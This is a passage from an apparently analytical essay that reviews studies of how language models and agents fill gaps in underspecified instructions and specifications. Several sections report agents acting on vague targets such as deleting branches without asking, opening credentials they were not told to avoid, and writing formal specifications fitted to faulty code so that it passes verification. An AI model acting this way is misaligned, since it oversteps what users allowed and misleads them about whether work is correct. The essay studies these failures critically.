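The developers in these studies talked to the people who wrote the requirements. De Bruijn and Dekkers's contractor knew from the start that the document was unclear, so it held workshops with the customer and wrote an elaborate design to clarify the requirements. Ribeiro's teams built software for their own company, knew its business, and discussed the requirements constantly. A count of defects leaves out the ambiguities that people resolved by talking, and the time they spent doing so. The workshops took 180 hours, but the project data do not show how much of the 30,000-hour overrun was spent working out what the requirements meant.

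When a model expands an instruction in one pass, there is no workshop. De Bruijn and Dekkers also speculate that ambiguity would do more harm in a document people think is good, because developers would question it less. They did not test this, but it is a reason for concern about specifications written by models, which tend to be fluent and well organised even when they are wrong.

Removing every ambiguity would be a mistake too. *On the role of ambiguity in RE* (2010) argues that treating ambiguity as a defect to avoid at all costs is too simple, and a small trial by de Bruijn and Dekkers illustrates why. They rewrote five ambiguous requirements, which took half a day and nearly doubled the average length, from 25 words to 46. Four became clear. The fifth still contained a vague word, and replacing it would have imposed a particular solution, restricting the design more than the customer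 wanted. That would have been a narrowing, like L2 in the tennis example.

### How well trained people follow intent

Even a competent person may not understand what a short instruction leaves out. An experiment with four US Army battalions, published in 2000, gives some idea of how often people do. Army commanders write a statement of intent, giving an operation's purpose and the result they want, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer fits.

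Each battalion commander received an order from above and had a week to turn it into a battalion order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The investigator wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their missions but could still serve the battalion commander's wider aims. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander described what each company commander should do, the company commanders described what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether the answers matched.

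This produced 32 episodes, and the battalion commanders judged 17 of them (53%) to be matches. In three of the 17, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the right decision by coincidence. In another three, the battalion commander accepted a decision substantially different from the one they had described, because the reasoning seemed to be heading the right way. Without those six, 11 matches remain, or 34% of the episodes.

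The sample of 32 episodes is small. Even if the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 36% to 69% for the first figure and from 20% to 52% for the second. But the episodes were not independent, because each company commander supplied two and each battalion eight. The investigator also chose situations that broke the plan, so the figures don't apply to operations that go smoothly. And making decisions under a detailed order is a different task from writing a specification, so 53% is not a benchmark for models.

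Still, these officers shared training, doctrine and a professional vocabulary, and they had briefed their plans to the commander whose intent they were following, but some of them disagreed with that commander about what a standard term such as "delay" meant. Time spent under the same commander, which ranged from a week to 21 months, made no clear difference. Reading the statement of intent may have helped, since the company commanders who matched referred to it specifically and those who did not match generally ignored it.

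A longer statement of intent isn't always better. One brigade commander at a training centre wrote a long one that mostly told each unit what to do. It took a battalion commander's request for clarification to get the brigade commander to name a single priority and explain that another unit could not get through without it. That short answer was arguably the clearer statement of intent.

### Which details are worth writing down

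Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested what happens when people write down more before a model starts work. Their 72 participants had all taken a requirements engineering course in the previous five years. Each used the free version of ChatGPT, with GPT-4o, to write a Python program that either suggested meeting start times based on the day's calendar or decided whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests. Both task descriptions deliberately left some rules unstated.

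The researchers randomly assigned 24 people to each of three conditions, balancing them for Python skill and experience with AI tools:

- *No specification*: participants could start prompting immediately.
- *Light template*: they first wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- *Full template*: they also had to state functional requirements, invariants (properties that hold in every valid run), prohibited behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties between valid answers.

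Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. The percentages below are the share of tests of each type that failed.

| | No specification | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Omitted constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
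| Tie-breaking | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The light template cut failures by 8.7% and the full template by 47.2%. Evidently headings alone did little, and the gain came from making people state rules that the model would otherwise have guessed. But a "Constraints" heading can't make people list constraints they haven't thought of, and programs from the full template still failed half the tests for omitted constraints. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

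The size of the effect is less certain than the percentages suggest. A simple comparison of the three groups gave a strong result (p < 0.001). After adjustment for other factors, failures with the full template were an estimated 0.48 times the level without a specification (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205).

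It is also unclear which headings helped. Functional requirements, invariants and prohibitions had the strongest associations with passing tests, while acceptance criteria were associated with failing them. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that acceptance criteria may have appeared more often in harder specifications. A simpler possibility is that this result again reflects the difference between the groups, since the light template as printed has a heading for acceptance criteria and the full one does not. Invariants and prohibitions have identical odds ratios, as one would expect if the same people wrote both.

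When prompting ChatGPT, participants mentioned only 60% of the items they had written in their full templates and 45% of those in their light ones. People who mentioned more had fewer failures (14.06 against 19.46), though the difference wasn't significant after adjustment.

The researchers then added a requirement to each task, for example that no Friday meeting may start after 15:00, and checked whether the revised programs failed any tests they had passed before. Two programs written without a specification did, as did two written with the light template and four written with the full one. Onagh and Nayebi describe the full template's regressions as shallower, which is true only in comparison with the light template. From the averages they report, the affected programs lost about one test each with the full template or no specification, and four or five each with the light template. With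 only eight affected programs, this is not firm evidence about how well specifications work when requirements change.

People's confidence in their programs changed more clearly. Without a specification, participants overestimated the share of hidden tests their program would pass by about 23 percentage points, both before and after the new requirement. With the full template, they underestimated it by 22 points at first and 18 later. People who have just listed a dozen ways a program could go wrong have more reason to doubt it. The initial error was almost as large as without a specification, though Onagh and Nayebi call the result better calibration. Underestimating is still safer, because someone who doubts a program is more likely to check it.

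GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model may guess more of the unstated rules correctly. A more basic difference from elaboration by a model is that the participants wrote these specifications themselves. Onagh and Nayebi note that they measured the effect of the whole exercise, including the planning and reflection, not just the wording. If a model fills in the same headings, the person skips that thinking and may lose some of the benefit.

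The hidden tests are also a proxy for intent. Onagh and Nayebi wrote them from the task descriptions and from rules they considered plausible for each task. The meeting task, for example, asks for times within "typical working hours" without defining them, so any test of that requirement depends on the hours the researchers had in mind. A participant who chose different but sensible hours would fail it. Some of the failures are therefore disagreements with the researchers about what is reasonable, and the experiment had no stakeholder who could settle them.

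## How models fill in what was not said

Every meeting program in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment needed a definition of "typical working hours". If the participant didn't supply one, ChatGPT had to. This answer is a *learned default*, which is what a model's training leads it to write when the instruction doesn't settle a question. For working hours, the default might be 9:00 to 17:00.

Defaults are often right, but models usually don't mark them as guesses in the specification. In the tennis specification, "Members log in" and "Members pay by card" look equally authoritative.

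### Guessing without saying so

Models can often tell that something is missing when asked directly. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognised ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, the models overwhelmingly gave a direct answer. Retrieved documents made the questions easier to answer but made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. So giving a model more background may improve its guesses while making it less likely to mention that it is guessing.

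Much weaker models behaved similarly. In *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) tested models on pairs of sentences such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash". The best model, Mistral 7B, identified the less specific sentence in 74% of comparisons. But when the task was to interpret the sentences, all the models treated the vague ones much like the specific ones and showed little uncertainty.

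A model can also keep applying a default to a person it doesn't suit. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes a building task with two speakers, one who left out details that the context made obvious and one who meant only the literal words. GPT, Claude and Gemini models filled the first speaker's gaps as intended in 89% to 98% of cases, but they often made mistakes with the literal speaker because they kept favouring what seemed plausible in context.

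A reader can correct a wrong default in a written specification before anyone acts on it, but an agent with access to live systems may act on one immediately. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on routine software operations, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They wrote 2,208 versions of instructions for 69 kinds of task, varying how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

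How clearly the instruction identified its target mattered most. When it named a unique target, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", the figure was 8.6%. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from the surroundings and went ahead. They were almost as likely to act when the potential damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%). By the expected-loss reasoning that favoured keeping the tennis club's records, they should have become more cautious as the stakes rose. Most of the configurations used small models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini), so the strongest current models may do better.

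### The arithmetic of many gaps

Even accurate defaults can leave a specification with a mistake in it, because a short instruction has so many gaps. Suppose an instruction leaves N gaps, and the model fills each one wrongly with probability ε. If the errors are independent, then:

P(every gap filled correctly) = (1 − ε)^N

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies the same rule to a chain of reasoning steps that must all be right. If a model fills 20 gaps with 95% accuracy on each, the chance of a specification without errors is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The table gives this chance for other values.

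| Accuracy on each gap | 5 gaps | 20 gaps | 50 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

To have a 90% chance of filling 20 gaps correctly, a model would need about 99.5% accuracy on each.

Errors are independent when a mistake on one gap doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. This is rarely true of real gaps. If a model assumes a commercial tennis centre instead of a members' club, it may get payment, approval and opening days wrong together. In the extreme case, all 20 answers depend on one assumption about the club, and if that assumption is right 95% of the time, the whole specification is right 95% of the time. At the other extreme, each answer is still right 95% of the time but no two errors ever occur together, so every specification contains exactly one error.

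The average number of errors is one per specification in each case (20 × 0.05), and dependence changes only how the errors are spread across specifications. So 36% is a rough guide for when the gaps are largely unrelated. Errors with a common cause are easier to fix, since one question about the club might correct several lines. They can also be harder to notice, because a model run several times may make the same mistake each time.

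### Sixty requirements that prompts left out

The 95% in this calculation is an assumption. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure in detail how often defaults match what people want. They collected 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from prompts already in use. GPT-4o generated the others by brainstorming or by examining smaller models' mistakes, and a generated requirement was included only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important.

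The researchers wrote prompts that stated only 10 of a task's 20 requirements. They checked the outputs of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini against all 20, mostly using another model, which agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of outputs satisfied it.

By this measure, the models guessed 41.1% of unstated requirements. They did best on format (70.7%), such as opening with a summary. They did worst on conditional requirements (22.9%), which apply only in some cases, such as a warning about weather that could affect a planned activity. This score was the lowest even though the checker counted an output as satisfactory whenever the condition didn't arise. The school's use of the tennis court is a condition of this sort, because it affects only Tuesday bookings.

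People also tend to specify the wrong requirements. The models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts even when these were left unstated, so developers had often spelled out what they would have got anyway. Only 14.3% of the requirements in those prompts were conditional, although conditional requirements were the ones that most needed to be stated.

All three models are now out of date. The newest, o3-mini, guessed 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama, and later models may well guess more. But the rate also depends heavily on the task. In a follow-up on health advice and lesson plans, models guessed only 25.1%. Since a requirement needed the support of just one annotator, an output that failed one may still have suited some people. The 41.1% measures agreement with a list of reasonable wishes, which is easier to compile than a list of what one particular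 person meant.

Models' accuracy on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as their accuracy on stated ones, depending on which other requirements the prompt included. For example, travel answers differed greatly in whether they included safety advice for people travelling alone when the prompts didn't mention it.

Model updates caused further changes. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. A team that relies on a default may not notice such a change, since it has no written requirement to test.

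Reading a few outputs is unlikely to reveal the problem. If a requirement applies to 20% of cases and the model violates it in half of those, one output in ten is wrong. Even a developer who recognizes every violation would have to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Someone making test bookings on random days would need 20 of them to have a 95% chance of trying a Tuesday, and would notice the error only if they knew about the school.

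### Why stating everything also hurt

An obvious remedy, putting every requirement in the prompt, can make models less likely to satisfy each one. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models satisfied it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average rate per requirement fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

Part of the reason is that requirements conflict. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than five points. For example, models asked to explain code to people with little programming knowledge were less likely to describe its dependencies or error handling. Accuracy also fell on some requirements without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples dropped by 81.3 points as the list of requirements grew, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a limited ability to follow many instructions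 at once.

In the main experiment, leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy on it by 22.6 points on average, more than the loss from a crowded prompt, so a shorter prompt isn't always better. It works better to omit requirements the model reliably meets without being told. A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state made Llama's prompts more than 40% shorter and raised average accuracy across all the requirements by 3.8 points. Another method kept most of the list but reworded and regrouped it, which raised accuracy by 5.8 points. The organisation of a long list therefore seems to matter at least as much as its length.

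These results also point to a risk in elaboration. The resulting specification is itself a long list, so the model's defaults may crowd out the few lines the person cared about.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

Responses to a single prompt are a limited test, because agents now work over many steps and can look for missing information as they go. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 48 tasks, including setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and compiling a sales report. The agents did not write a specification first, so the results show how they fill gaps while acting.

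Each task came in a full version and six versions with gaps, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In the full version of one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must provide "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal includes the file's name but no instruction for what to do with it. Gaps in context can leave it unclear which data source is authoritative, and gaps in constraints leave it unclear what the agent may open or change.

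The researchers paired each of five models with each of four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. The models were two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6, plus GLM-5.3. Each of the 20 pairings attempted all seven versions of 48 tasks three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

A run was *complete* if it produced the required result by the required steps. It was *compliant* if it obeyed the rules in the full version, including any the agent had not seen. It was a *success* if it was both. All figures below are percentages. The last column is an estimate of how many runs would have succeeded if someone had answered the agents' questions.

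| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Success | Agent asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
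| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since no agent could work out from a file name that someone wanted a line count. Some of it came from agents that sensibly stopped to wait for an answer to their questions. Nobody replied, and those runs counted as incomplete. Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points and led to the highest token use of any kind of gap. Agents used about 174,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, compared with 107,000 for the full version, possibly because they had to search for and compare more sources.

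By contrast, unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every one of those runs broke a rule.

This kind of failure is hard to detect from the finished work. In a task about website logs, one DeepSeek model produced the same report, byte for byte, in all 12 of its runs under two harnesses with full or ambiguous constraints. It had opened secret material in some of those runs, but a user who received only the report could not have told which ones.

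Strong performance with full instructions didn't carry over to instructions with gaps. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on the full versions, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when results were averaged across the six versions with gaps.

### Breaking a rule nobody mentioned

The compliance figures raise the question of whether an agent drifts from the person's intent when it breaks a rule it was never told. The answer isn't simple, as the task of scheduling a meeting with a customer shows.

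The full version forbids the agent from opening protected profiles or "validation packets", and the description of the packet tool warns that the tool exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to use any validation material that appears useful. An agent that opens the packet still fails the compliance check.

There is a good case for calling this drift, because the person would immediately confirm that nobody should open the credentials, so the rule is part of what they meant. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) evaluates agents on requirements like this, which users expect but never state. For example, if someone asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment, a good agent might still let calls from emergency contacts through.

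But an agent could infer the need for emergency calls from the situation, whereas the scheduling agent is explicitly invited to look and gets no warning about credentials. A conscientious human assistant would probably have opened the packet too.

An agent can drift without being to blame. It drifts whenever it settles an open question against the person's wishes, whether or not it could have known better, as with the tennis court's Tuesdays. When the instruction invites the action, the question is no longer open, and the person's own words already differ from their intent before the model acts.

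The zero success rate for missing constraints includes both situations, because the rules for constructing these versions allowed such invitations. It therefore shows how much can go wrong when a person leaves out the limits, but it doesn't measure how often agents drift or misbehave. The ambiguous versions are a somewhat fairer test of judgment. In the scheduling task, the ambiguous version still forbids the agent from retrieving anything clearly secret, although its tool descriptions make the packet sound necessary. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents complied in 46.6% of runs.

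### What answers to the agents' questions might have recovered

Since nobody answered the agents, Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the average success of the same model and harness on the full version of the task, which gives the agent complete information. A run without a question keeps its actual result, J, while a run with a question is scored as F.

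The estimate is generous because it assumes that the answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had started with it. It also leaves out any rules the agent broke before asking.

Even so, answers to the agents' questions would have helped much more with missing goals than with missing constraints. With answers, estimated success with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, overtaking the version with an ambiguous goal, where agents asked less often. With missing constraints, it rises only from zero to 3.2%, because agents asked about them in only 4.9% of runs. About 65% of the runs where they did ask would have succeeded with answers.

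The study by Ji and colleagues suggests why. Their agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but hardly more often as the potential damage grew. When the target is vague, the agent has a concrete question to ask, such as which branch to delete, but when a rule is missing, the task can still look complete, so the agent may see no reason to stop.

The harness greatly affected how often agents asked the user questions. With NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of runs with gaps, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. Ji and colleagues saw a similar difference with Codex-5.1-mini, which asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another. They suspect the model asks more when the harness has an explicit tool for questioning the user, but they did not test this separately.

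### Well-cited answers to a different question

Deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations, face the same problem when a question is too broad. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) began by studying what real users leave out. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work. If an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the question until they were satisfied.

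This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 pairs, the final question contained something new. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope, such as a period, place or population; 37% lacked a precise technical term; and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as what to compare. Some lacked more than one of these.

The percentages are a rough guide because they come from only three users, and those users may have learned some of the technical terms from the first report.

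Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from nearly 900 questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave the complete and shortened questions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools, and graded every answer on how well it answered the complete question. On the ResearchQA benchmark, removing all three kinds of detail lowered DR Tulu's average score from 0.79 to 0.29, Tongyi's from 0.84 to 0.33 and GPT-5.4's from 0.61 to 0.22. On the other two benchmarks, scores fell by 26% to 53%. Removing scope and terminology lowered scores more than removing preferences, though few of the questions contained preferences to remove.

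The share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Checking the references would therefore not have shown a reader that the report answered a different question.

One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with inhaled tranexamic acid. When the researchers removed "tonsillectomy" from the question, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. That was a reasonable answer to the shorter question, but of little use to someone treating tonsillectomy patients. Other omissions did no harm. When a question about an eczema treatment no longer specified the severity, DR Tulu still discussed moderate-to-severe eczema and kept its perfect score.

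With all three kinds of detail removed, the agents gave no sign of noticing the omissions in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. In the remaining runs, the agents stated an assumption and carried on.

Stating an assumption didn't improve the answers. In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the intent was harder to guess. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can read and correct it.

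The searches partly show where the missing details came from. Wen and colleagues traced each word or word fragment in a search query to where it first appeared: the user's question, an earlier search or a retrieved document. If it appeared in none of these, they attributed it to the model's own knowledge. When questions lost detail, a smaller share of the search terms came from the user, and in most cases a larger share came from the model.

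Part of this shift is automatic, because a shorter question has fewer words to reuse. The agents retrieved more documents that they had not seen before, which could have supplied other terms. But they did not take a larger share of their new search terms from those documents, and DR Tulu and Tongyi took a smaller share. The agents also switched more often between aspects of a topic and used fewer searches to narrow one down.

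## What models add, drop and change when they write specifications

When a model writes a specification before acting on a short instruction, it writes down many of its guesses, and researchers can compare each line with the text it started from. If an agent acts on the instruction directly, its guesses are scattered through logs and search queries. The comparisons show the same kinds of drift as the tennis specification, along with errors that arise when a model copies its own plan into the final document.

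### Errors in generated class diagrams

A *class diagram* is a common form of software specification. It has a box for each kind of thing in the system (a *class*), a list of what the system stores about it, and lines between related boxes. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek-R1 produce class diagrams from 20 teaching exercises, each describing a system in ordinary English. They ran each exercise three times and compared the exercise, the model's written reasoning and the finished diagram to find where each error began.

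Four kinds of error separate the reasoning from the exercise:

| Kind of error | What the exercise describes | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported entity | A film shop orders a film when it isn't available | Added classes for a supplier and a restocking order |
| Unsupported relation | A project uses requirements and produces a system | Made the requirements and the system parts of the project |
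| Over-specific detail | Receptionists enter "new patient information" | Listed particular fields, including date of birth |
| Missed requirement | Tables consist of rows and columns | Created classes for tables, rows and cells, but not columns |

The unsupported relation makes the requirements a kind of "part" that, in a class diagram, stops existing when the whole does. A program built from the diagram might therefore delete the requirements whenever someone deleted the project.

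In other errors, the diagram did not match the model's reasoning. In one run, the reasoning allowed many order lines to refer to the same type of product, but the diagram allowed only one order line per type. In another, the reasoning included an account's number and balance, but the diagram contained only the balance.

The reported averages imply 421 errors in the 60 runs, or about seven per run. Of these, 48% arose between the reasoning and the diagram, and 31% between the exercise and the reasoning. The other 21% were flaws within the reasoning, such as going back and forth about whether to include a class.

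The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro made far fewer copying errors. When it was run once on each of the same 20 exercises, only six of about 104 errors arose between reasoning and diagram. But departures from the exercise rose from about 2.2 per run to 3.0. Twenty runs are too few to establish a trend, though the result suggests that a model can get much better at following its own plan without getting better at basing that plan on the text.

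DeepSeek-R1 made fewer departures from the text on exercises that scored higher for complexity (a correlation of −0.375). The complexity score is based on word and sentence counts, so it mostly measures length. Longer descriptions may leave the model less to guess, as Rahmanian and colleagues also suggest.

These counts measure departures from the text, not from anyone's intent. The researchers required explicit support in the exercise for every class, relation and detail. By that rule the supplier is an error, even though a shop that orders films needs a supplier. Two people who independently marked the same runs agreed less about departures from the exercise (an agreement score of 80%) than about copying errors (94%), partly because unsupported guesses are hard to tell from reasonable elaborations.

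A model can quote its source and still misinterpret it. DeepSeek-R1 often repeated a phrase from the exercise and then drew a conclusion that the phrase didn't support. For example, just after repeating that people create and update requirements throughout a project, it made the requirements part of the project.

### Clear sentences, invented requirements

A specification can be easy to read and still contain requirements that nobody asked for. In *From Online User Feedback to Requirements* (Mallya, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025), five small open models turned 90 app reviews into requirements specifications, using five styles of prompt. One researcher then gave the results separate scores from 1 to 5 for structure, completeness, conciseness, clarity and *fidelity*, which depended on the proportion of fabricated requirements.

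Four of the five models scored 3 for fidelity with every style of prompt, and 4 or 5 for clarity in 19 of their 20 combinations of model and prompt style. The paper's summary gives a combined range of 2 to 3 for fidelity and conciseness, but all the 2s are for conciseness. The fifth model, Phi-3 Mini, scored 4 for fidelity with most prompts but 2 or 3 for clarity.

*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) is an extended paper that repeats these results, so it does not count as a separate evaluation. The evaluation had a single rater and used models that are now old. It is better evidence that a specification can rate differently on clarity and fidelity than of how faithful current models are.

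Low fidelity is easy to miss in fluent text because readers can judge clarity from the specification alone but need the source to judge fidelity. If a review asks for a dark mode, "The system shall provide a dark mode option" is a faithful requirement. "The system shall switch to dark mode at sunset" is just as clear and testable, but readers would have to check the review to see that nobody asked for it. A high completeness score doesn't rule out such additions, because a specification can cover every request in the reviews and still add requirements that aren't in them.

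Vague filler causes a different problem. Suppose the tennis specification had a fifth line, "The page is user-friendly". The secretary would hardly object, and no booking could clearly violate it. But a coding agent still has to guess what it means, perhaps larger buttons or fewer confirmation screens, and it does so after the secretary has finished reading.

Models seem to invent less when they are given related requirements as context. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) used an automatic detector to check generated tests for numbers, entities, actions and conditions with no basis in the requirements. The detector flagged 25%, 51% and 28% of tests in three datasets when the model was given one requirement at a time, and 10%, 16% and 11% when it was also given related requirements. In the second dataset, however,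 the average number of unsupported items per flagged test rose from about 1.3 to 3.2 with the added context.

Models that derived requirements from existing code had even less room to invent them. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a model described 114 requirements as implemented, and human reviewers found that only 7 of them were not in the program. The two studies used different methods, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Requirements taken from code describe what the program does, which may differ from what people wanted it to do.

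### Formal specifications fitted to faulty programs

Working from code is most dangerous when the specification is supposed to reveal whether the code is right. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 human-written programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each contest problem with a program and had them write a formal specification, without telling them which programs were faulty. A *verifier*, software that tries to prove that a program meets its specification, then checked each program against its specification.

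If the program is faulty, a faithful specification should make the proof fail, but so can a specification that is wrong in some other way. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the faulty programs on test cases to see which results each specification accepted. Each model produced a usable and faithful specification for only 24% to 26% of the faulty programs. GPT-5.5's true rate may be higher, because 303 of its specifications were too complex or inconclusive to classify. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

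In 185 of 2,709 attempts, the verifier proved that a faulty program met its specification. Some of these specifications were too weak to rule out the wrong answers. In other cases, which Wang and colleagues call *misled*, the model had fitted the specification to the faulty program.

The automatic checks labelled 111 of the 185 as misled and 74 as weak. This split is rough because the tests ran only the faulty program, and a misled specification, which copies the fault, can accept the same wrong answers as a weak one, which is too loose. But people who classified a sample of 150 specifications by hand also found more misled (48) than weak (27).

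One of the contest problems shows how a faulty program can pass verification. It describes a diamond-shaped pattern that starts as one cell and, at each step, gains every cell that shares a side with it. At size n, the pattern has 2n(n − 1) + 1 cells. Suppose a programmer forgets the final "+ 1", and a model reads the program and specifies that the result must equal 2n(n − 1). The verifier will prove that the program meets this specification for every size, although every answer is wrong.

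The proof is valid and shows that the program does only what the specification permits. But the specification came from the program, so the proof doesn't show whether the program solves the problem. A user who sees only the word "verified" will trust the faulty program more than before.

Specifications that copy the code can also be more likely to pass. On the 500 correct programs, 22.7% of specifications passed when the models were given only the code, 18.5% when they were also given the problem, and 9.3% without the body of the code. For the diamond problem, GPT-5.5 copied the formula when it had only the code, and the verifier proved it immediately. When it also had the problem, it defined the pattern step by step, as the problem does, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. A team that kept only specifications that passed would have kept the first, although the second was arguably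 closer to the requirement.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the requirement from the code by having the model first work out the expected behaviour from the problem alone. The model then wrote a specification using the code and revised it after feedback from the verifier, while a second model judged when to stop. The method raised the share of faulty programs with a faithful specification from 25.0% to 29.5% across the three models.

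For GPT-5.5, however, the revisions reduced the number from 256 to 251, after a peak in the first round. The researchers suggest that repeated repair can pull a specification towards the faulty code. A drop of five is weak evidence for this, but the risk is plausible because a failed proof doesn't show whether the program or the specification needs to change.

GPT-5.5 was much better at judging the programs in ordinary language. On a subset of 557 programs, it used a method called HoarePrompt to reason through the code and decide whether it met the requirement. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on faulty programs, was 91%. Since the model could often recognise a faulty program without a formal specification, much of the failure seems to come from the difficulty of writing a faithful one.

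### Image generators that rewrite the prompt

Image generation is a widely used example of elaboration outside software. The user types a short description, and a language model expands it before another model draws the picture. When OpenAI released DALL-E 3 to developers in 2023, GPT-4 rewrote every prompt. OpenAI's *What’s new with DALL·E-3?* said developers could not turn this off, because very detailed prompts gave significantly better results.

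OpenAI also used the rewriting to apply its own policies. The *DALL E 3 System Card* reports that the company tested whether the system refused or modified requests for pictures of public figures. A changed prompt could therefore reflect a safety rule as well as a guess about what the user wanted.

Some users noticed the additions. In the forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer describes how the rewrite added a soft blue sky and wispy clouds to a sunflower prompt. The developer liked the image but thought the rewrite was too much. Adding "Do not revise my prompt" had no effect. Microsoft's *prompt transformation* page says this kind of rewriting enriches the prompt "while maintaining intent".

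*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,893 people in December 2023. Each participant had to make at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image as closely as possible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the older DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts alone, which greatly reduced the rewriting. Participants didn't know that a model might change their words.

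When GPT-4 rewrote their prompts only a little, DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users on similarity to the target image. The usual rewriting cut that advantage by 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%), to 0.0069. Jahani and colleagues read some of the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

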